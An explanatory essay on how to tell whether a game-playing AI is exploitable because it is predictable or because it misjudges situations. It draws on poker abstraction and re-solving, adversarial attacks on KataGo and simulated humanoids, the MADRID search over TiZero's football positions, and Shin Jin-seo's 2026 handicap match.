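Waugh and colleagues prove that a finer description never makes the player's strategy more exploitable if the opponent has the whole game available during solving. The CFR-BR program fits this result. It used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011, but its solver looked for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game, and exploitability fell from 106 to 37 mbb. At least 69 of Hyperborean's 106 mbb therefore didn't come from the simplified game's inability to represent better play. Much of Hyperborean's grouping error probably came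 from training against an opponent that shared its misjudgments, and self-play may have had the same effect on KataGo.

The two parts of exploitability can also offset each other. Johanson and colleagues examined a strategy solved with payoffs that wrongly added 7% to every win. Its exploitability in the real game was 227 mbb, compared with 235 for a strategy solved with the correct payoffs. They suggest the wrong payoffs may have masked some of the grouping errors.

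In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions consistently reduced exploitability, with diminishing returns. Larger abstractions can fail to reduce exploitability, as they did in Leduc poker, but such failures seem to have been uncommon in the abstractions that competitors used.

### Unfamiliar bets in no-limit hold'em

Nobody can compute an exact best response in full no-limit hold'em, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested poker programs with a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker has access to the program's strategy and starts by treating every private hand the program could hold as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it. If the program bets 80% of the time with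 one hand and 20% with another, a bet multiplies the ratio of the first hand's probability to the second's by four.

The attacker then chooses its action by looking one step ahead. It allows for the program folding immediately, but otherwise assumes that neither player will bet any more. Like any attack, this crude one gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual competition, including the second and third from 2016. Each had an exploitability of more than 3,180 mbb, which is more than four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. The top three programs of 2016 had differed by less than 24 mbb in matches against each other.

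They also found where the losses came from. The table compares Hyperborean 2014, which grouped its cards, with a large program that distinguished every hand but allowed only a few bet sizes.

| Bets the attacker could make | Hyperborean 2014 (mbb) | Program without card groups (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Only sizes in the program's simplified game | At least 4,789 | 90 |
| 56 sizes | At least 4,675 | At least 2,403 |

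The small drop in Hyperborean's column is within measurement uncertainty, so unfamiliar bets added no detectable losses. Its losses came from the card groups. The other program was nearly unexploitable as long as the opponent used familiar bets. Only 90 of its 2,403 mbb came from solving error, and running the solver for longer could have removed at most that amount. Rounding unfamiliar bets accounted for at least the remaining 2,313.

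The figure of 90 comes from an exact calculation. The local attacker lost 536 mbb to this program when limited to familiar bets, so it can miss a weakness entirely.

### Re-solving with the actual bet

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, handled unfamiliar bets differently. It began with a blueprint, a precomputed solution to a simplified game. From the third round of betting, it solved the rest of the hand again while playing, treating each combination of cards separately. When the opponent made a bet that wasn't in its simplified game, it added that exact bet and solved again.

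This is harder in poker than in Go, where the best move depends only on the position and what can follow. Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with a small game. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 on average if it landed heads and loses her $0.50 on average if it landed tails. Or she can keep it and let the second player guess how it landed. She then loses $1 if he guesses correctly and wins $1 if he doesn't.

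Suppose he expects her to keep three quarters of the heads and half of the tails. Then 60% of the coins she keeps are heads, so his best reply is to guess heads every time. But if she instead sells whenever the coin is heads and keeps it whenever it is tails, she wins an average of $0.75. If he guesses heads only a quarter of the time, she can't average more than zero. This rate depends on the selling prices, even though she has already decided not to sell by the time he guesses. If the prices were reversed, he should guess heads three quarters of the time.

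A program that re-solves on the assumption that its opponent has played as expected can make the same mistake as the guesser. It corrects a misreading but becomes predictable. Libratus avoided this with a procedure that can be described in four steps:

1. The program works out how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given its own strategy so far.
2. It builds a detailed version of the rest of the hand that includes the actual bet.
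3. For each hand the opponent might hold, the model opponent can either enter this new game or take a fixed payment. The payment equals the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth.
4. The program solves this extended game and plays its own part of the solution.

The fixed payment serves the same purpose as the option to sell the coin. If the new strategy defended badly against some hand, the model opponent would enter the game with that hand and win more than the payment, so the solver has to defend against every hand.

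Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of re-solving in a smaller form of poker with three bet sizes, one of which the program's version left out. Rounding the missing bet gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb, and their best form of re-solving reduced this to 119 mbb. In one test with cards merged into 200 groups, re-solving also cut exploitability from 284 to 49 mbb.

In a version of that test with 30,000 groups, re-solving without the safeguard raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while the best safeguarded method lowered it to 9 mbb. Unsafe re-solving often worked well in other tests, so its main fault is that it is unreliable.

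### Why search could repair the misreading

Re-solving works because the solver builds its new description from the rules. The rules specify what every hand and every bet is worth at the end, so the solver can distinguish two hands that the blueprint merged without relying on the blueprint to do so. It needs the blueprint only for its starting probabilities and the opponent's fixed payoffs.

Those payments are estimates and can be wrong. Brown and Sandholm prove that if each estimate is off by at most Δ, a version of their method produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available by changing play only in the re-solved parts. Even a poor strategy can give a good estimate of what a situation is worth. In one of their games, an abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size produced a strategy that an opponent could beat by 112 mbb in one seat, yet its estimate of the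 game's value was 35 mbb, close to the true 37.

KataGo doesn't have this advantage with rings, because its network wrongly estimates what the position is worth. A poker hand also ends after four rounds of betting, so it is feasible to solve the last two completely, whereas a game of Go can continue for hundreds of moves.

Libratus might still have to round a bet in the early rounds, where it followed its blueprint. A third part of the program, the self-improver, dealt with this by adding missing branches to the blueprint and solving them. There were too many possible branches to add them all in advance, so the program chose where to add them based on its opponents' actual moves.

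Adding bet sizes resembles KataGo's retraining on attacks that people had found, but bet sizes are easier to cover because, unlike attacks on rings of stones, they lie along a single scale. Each added size therefore also reduces the rounding error for nearby bets.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days and won by 147 mbb per hand. The professionals had much more time to look for weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous opponents did. Their loss is good evidence that Libratus had no weakness a strong human could easily exploit, but it doesn't put an upper limit on Libratus's exploitability.

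DeepStack, another poker program from that period, used a similar form of re-solving. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) made re-solving practical even early in a hand, so a program no longer had to rely on a precomputed strategy or round its opponent's bets. But a search that stops before the end of the hand needs estimates of the value of the positions where it stops, and those estimates can be wrong.

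## How to tell which weakness is at work

Poker researchers could separate the two parts of exploitability because they could calculate a best response both with and without the program's merged hands. Nobody can do that for full-sized Go or a simulated robot, so researchers have to change something about the player or its situation and observe the effect. It helps to use several of these tests, because any one of them can mislead.

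### Telling the player the plan

If the habitual rock player learns that his opponent will throw paper every time, he switches to scissors and wins every round. He lacked only information about his opponent. A player who knows his opponent's plan and still responds badly must be misjudging something.

A single plan may not reveal the misjudgment, though. The rock player who wrongly thinks a win with rock counts double would also answer paper with scissors. But if he learns that his opponent will throw rock 70% of the time and scissors 30%, he will choose rock. He expects rock to earn 0.6 points a round, but it really earns 0.3, and paper would earn 0.4.

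To reveal the opponent's plan to a Go program, a tester can make its search use the opponent's actual moves instead of predicted ones. If KataGo's search followed the cyclic adversary's moves all the way to the capture, it would probably detect the danger in time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that KataGo has no blind spot. Revealing only the next few moves would be fairer, because the network would still have to judge whether the ring is safe. With people, even a short description can reveal too much, because a novice told that the opponent wants to capture a ring now knows what to look for.

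### Checking an evaluation against the truth

A researcher can also compare the player's evaluation of a fixed position with the result under correct play. This works very well for the pass attack, where KataGo was almost certain of winning one move before it lost.

The comparison has to use a position where the ring is already lost, or where a strong player can show which move saves it. A position from early in a cyclic attack is unsuitable, because KataGo is well ahead at that stage and its high estimate is reasonable. It loses because of what it does much later, so the final result is little evidence that its early judgment was wrong.

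The test is harder to apply in games with simultaneous or hidden choices, because a choice has no single correct value until the opponent's strategy is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, throwing rock is worth anything from −1 to 1, depending on how often the opponent throws paper or scissors. One can still check whether a player knows the payoffs.

### Humanoids that do better blind

Wu changed only one feature of ring positions, by breaking the ring, and this restored KataGo's judgment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did something similar with simulated robots.

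In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner tries to reach a finish line and the blocker tries to stop it. Each receives data on its own joints, including their speed and the forces on them, and on the position of the other's joints. The robots in these games had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents.

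The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner. The new blocker could play against the runner as often as it liked but had no access to the runner's network. It received a reward only at the end of each bout.

This blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner usually falls over without touching it. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with fixed numbers typical of the start of a bout. They kept everything else the same, including the blocker.

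| Blocker | Blocker's wins when the runner can see it | Blocker's wins when the runner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Losing sight of an ordinary blocker makes the runner worse, as one would expect. Against the adversary, it makes the runner almost unbeatable.

A runner that can't react to its opponent is, if anything, easier to predict. If the adversary won by anticipating where the runner would go, it should have done at least as well against the blind runner. It did worse, so the harm must come through the runner's information about the adversary's body. This suggests misperception, in which the runner's network responds to a harmless body on the ground as if it called for a very different movement.

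Masking alone wouldn't prove this, because it can also help a player who sees the position correctly but reacts predictably. If a goalkeeper always dives the way the kicker leans, a kicker can lean left and shoot right. The goalkeeper would then do better with his eyes shut, even though he sees the lean perfectly well. But the kicker follows the feint with a shot, while the adversary stays on the ground. The victim's fall is a bad reply to anything the adversary might do next.

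Gleave and colleagues also checked whether any strange opponent would disrupt the runner. A blocker that applied no force to its joints and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of bouts, so the adversary had evidently found particular positions that disrupted the runner. In a penalty shootout between humanoids, though, these two opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so beating a victim there is weaker evidence of a carefully chosen attack.

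In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the tactic won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents managed. Adversaries also did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. The researchers attribute this to the fewer numbers needed to describe such a body's position (15, compared with 24 for a humanoid), which leaves the adversary less to manipulate. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

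The researchers fitted a statistical model to the activations in the victims' networks during bouts against an ordinary opponent. Under that model, the victims' activations were least likely when they faced the adversaries. They were nearly as unlikely against random opponents, yet most victims beat those opponents easily. Unusual activations may be useful as a warning, but they don't show that a player is making a mistake.

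Further training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. One that trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48% before the extra training. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner.

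The new adversaries won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. That might work against a runner that sees the obstacle correctly but always takes the same path, so retraining may have replaced one kind of weakness with the other. Repeating the masking test on the new adversaries would help show whether it did.

### Searching for positions instead of opponents

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method that looks for mistakes by searching for starting positions in which a team plays badly, without training an opponent. The researchers applied it to TiZero, a program that learned eleven-a-side simulated football over 45 days of large-scale training.

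MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell and each of 51 comparison teams, it stores the position in which TiZero has done worst so far. It then repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, and keeps the new position if it has a higher score on this formula:

score = V(comparison team, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

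V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps (a full match lasts 3,000). If a comparison team scores against TiZero from a position where neither side scores when TiZero plays a copy of itself, the position's score is 1.

The comparison teams were three simple built-in bots and 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training. TiZero outplayed them from random positions, but in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero.

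In some of these positions, TiZero passed to a teammate who was clearly offside or shot into its own goal. Both are mistakes whatever the opponents are planning, so they look like misjudgments. TiZero's players also sprint all the time and tend to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an opponent walked the ball past three defenders and scored. The cause could be a fixed habit or a failure to recognise what a slow opponent is doing, and we can't tell which from the score.

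When a test starts from a fixed position, TiZero's earlier choices can't have caused the trouble. But football is partly chance, and MADRID scores each position by averaging only four attempts. A position that gives a score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect average, and a search that keeps the highest scores will tend to collect such lucky results. Some of the positions may also never arise in a real match, in which case the mistake is real but no opponent can exploit it.

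### Randomising choices and changing the victim

A predictable player should benefit a lot from randomising its choices, and a player with a blind spot much less. The humanoid runner already chose its movements partly at random and still lost 86% of bouts. This is only weak evidence of a blind spot, because small variations in how a robot moves its joints don't amount to a different plan.

The test can also make a blind spot look like predictability. Suppose an attack on a Go program depends on 20 particular replies, and randomising changes each of them 5% of the time. The attack then goes as planned in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of games, although the program's judgment is no better. The attacker should therefore retrain against the randomised player before anyone draws a conclusion. Adapting the attacker can change the result, as it did for KataGo's retrained networks, which beat the old adversary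 but lost to an adapted one.

Trying an attack on independently trained systems can show that they share a weakness. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies (2017)* reports that small input changes that interfere with one program playing an Atari game also interfere with others trained on the same game. This suggests that the cause lies in the task or the training rather than in one network's peculiarities. It doesn't identify the type of weakness, because attacks on predictable strategies can transfer too. Playing paper, for example, works against anyone who throws rock too often, whatever their reasons. Failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared blind spot either. The cyclic adversary won few games against other Go programs, yet people beat several of those programs by attacking rings of stones.

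### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A player can beat a strong program without exploiting any weakness in it. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times put this head start at 18.5 points, while Lantz, in *go lives*, calls it only a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. The descriptions are compatible because a move that early is worth many points.

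Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reported before the match that Shin had prepared by playing an AI of similar strength. He still lost the first game. Son, who covered it for the same newspaper, wrote that KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought KataGo might have lost about a point with the move, but it made a month of preparation useless.

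In the second game, Shin followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. Reports disagree about who started the sequence and which opening it was. The Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo opened with it, while International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says Shin steered the game into it and calls it the "AlphaGo joseki". The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), instead identifies it as Mi Yuting's flying dagger and says Shin chose it to leave KataGo less room to catch up. Shin later won a fight in the centre and finished 4.5 points ahead. He won the third game by 11.5 points, concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting.

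None of these reports describes a cyclic attack. Shin said before the match that clever moves could trick programs into mistakes in AlphaGo's day, but that a player now has to rely on skill against them.

The points also suggest that Shin didn't exploit KataGo. If he started 18.5 points ahead and won by 4.5 and 11.5, KataGo gained 14 points on him in one of its defeats and 7 in the other. With a lead that large, correct play almost certainly wins for Black, so his victories are practically no evidence of how exploitable KataGo is. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, starts without a handicap.

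The match also shows how the evaluation test can mislead. The broadcast's computer estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of a game with this handicap, but he lost the first game. His loss doesn't reveal a blind spot, because these estimates come from programs that learned by playing opponents of their own strength, and Shin is weaker than KataGo. In the third game, his estimated chance never fell below 95%, so there was no sudden reversal of the kind typical when KataGo loses a ring.

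Three games are too few to rule out blind spots in KataGo, and Shin wasn't trying to find one. KataGo also had only 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News. The games also don't show whether Shin's study uncovered any useful habits, though he said afterwards that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A program that models its opponent as equally strong has little reason to set traps, so it may miss chances against a weaker player, but that doesn't make it exploitable.

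### The tests side by side

In the table, "expected" marks results that follow from how the player works but have no direct experiment behind them.

| Case | Told the plan | Evaluation compared with the truth | One feature changed | Choices randomised | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual rock player | Switches to scissors | Knows the payoffs | No position to change | Average loss falls to zero | Paper beats anyone who favours rock |
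| Pass attack on KataGo | Expected: avoids the loss once shown the final pass | Above 99.5% in lost positions | Not tested | Expected: little help | Another AlphaZero-style program made a similar error |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | Expected: still errs unless shown the capture | Usually above 99% until shortly before the capture | Breaking the ring restores its judgment | Expected: mainly disrupts memorised sequences | Few wins without adaptation, but people beat several programs |
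| Humanoid runner | Not tested | Not measured | Hiding the adversary cuts losses from 86% to 1% | Movements already partly random | Not tested in this game |
| Image classifier | Expected: correct only if it can undo the exact change | Wrong label, often with high confidence | Removing the added pattern restores the label | Small gain | Attacks often transfer |
| Poker program, solving error | Expected: finds a better reply | Correct payoffs in the simplified game | Not tested | Correct frequencies remove the error | Not tested |
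| Poker program, grouping error | Expected: still plays merged hands alike | Misjudges some hands and pots | Allowing only familiar bets cuts one program's losses from at least 2,403 mbb to 90 | Better frequencies can remove part of the loss | Four programs from the annual competition were all highly exploitable |

The evidence for the humanoids comes almost entirely from one column of results. It is strong because the same change had opposite effects against the two blockers, but nobody has compared the runner's estimate of its chances with its actual chances. For the cyclic attack, the evaluation and the edited positions both suggest that the attacked program misjudges certain positions.

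### Whether the two weaknesses are really different

One objection is that a blind spot is itself a form of predictability. The cyclic adversary can use KataGo's error only because KataGo keeps making it. *Beyond the Board*, an article about the transformer experiment, suggests that self-play might reinforce predictable patterns that adversaries can exploit.

The distinction also blurs in the other direction, because a predictable player arguably misjudges his opponent. The rock player acts as if his opponent threw at random, in which case his habit would do him no harm. On this view, his mistake is a false picture of his opponent, much as KataGo's is a false picture of the board.

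The best way to tell which weakness is at work is to ask what has to change to repair it. If a player can repair it by changing only how often it chooses each option, while keeping the distinctions it already makes between situations, the weakness is predictability. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock can reduce his exploitability to zero by throwing each move at random a third of the time. He doesn't need to know more about his opponent, because no opponent can beat that strategy on average.

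Mixing can't fully make up for a player confusing two situations that need different actions, as the earlier two-action example showed. The humanoid runner could ignore its opponent, but then it would lose to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time instead of 47%. To do well against both blockers, it has to correctly interpret what it sees.

This also answers the point about repetition, because repeating only sound moves costs a Go program nothing.

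The reply doesn't sort every case neatly. The rock player who thinks that rock counts double belongs with those who misjudge, because he has a false belief about the game. But he needs the same repair as the predictable players, since mixing equally would make him unexploitable even if he kept that belief. The belief would matter again as soon as he tried to exploit someone else's habits.

A team of dissimilar networks is a more serious difficulty. Suppose ten Go networks each have a different blind spot, and an attack on one wins 90% of games against that network and none against the others. If the team picks a network at random before each game, an attacker who must commit to one attack wins only 9% of games. Evenly matched players would each win half, so this attack gives no evidence that the team is exploitable. But the random choice only hides the ten blind spots and doesn't remove any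 of them.

The protection could disappear during a game if the opening moves reveal which network is playing, because the attacker can then switch to the matching attack and win up to 90% of games again. The team could prevent this by drawing a new network before every move, but how well that works depends on the type of error. A ring often stays in danger for many moves, and a single good move from any of the other nine networks may save it, whereas a wrong pass can lose the game at once. If one network in ten would pass wrongly and there are ten opportunities in a game, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

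The example also assumes that no two networks share a blind spot, but the Go programs that people have beaten by attacking rings of stones do share one.
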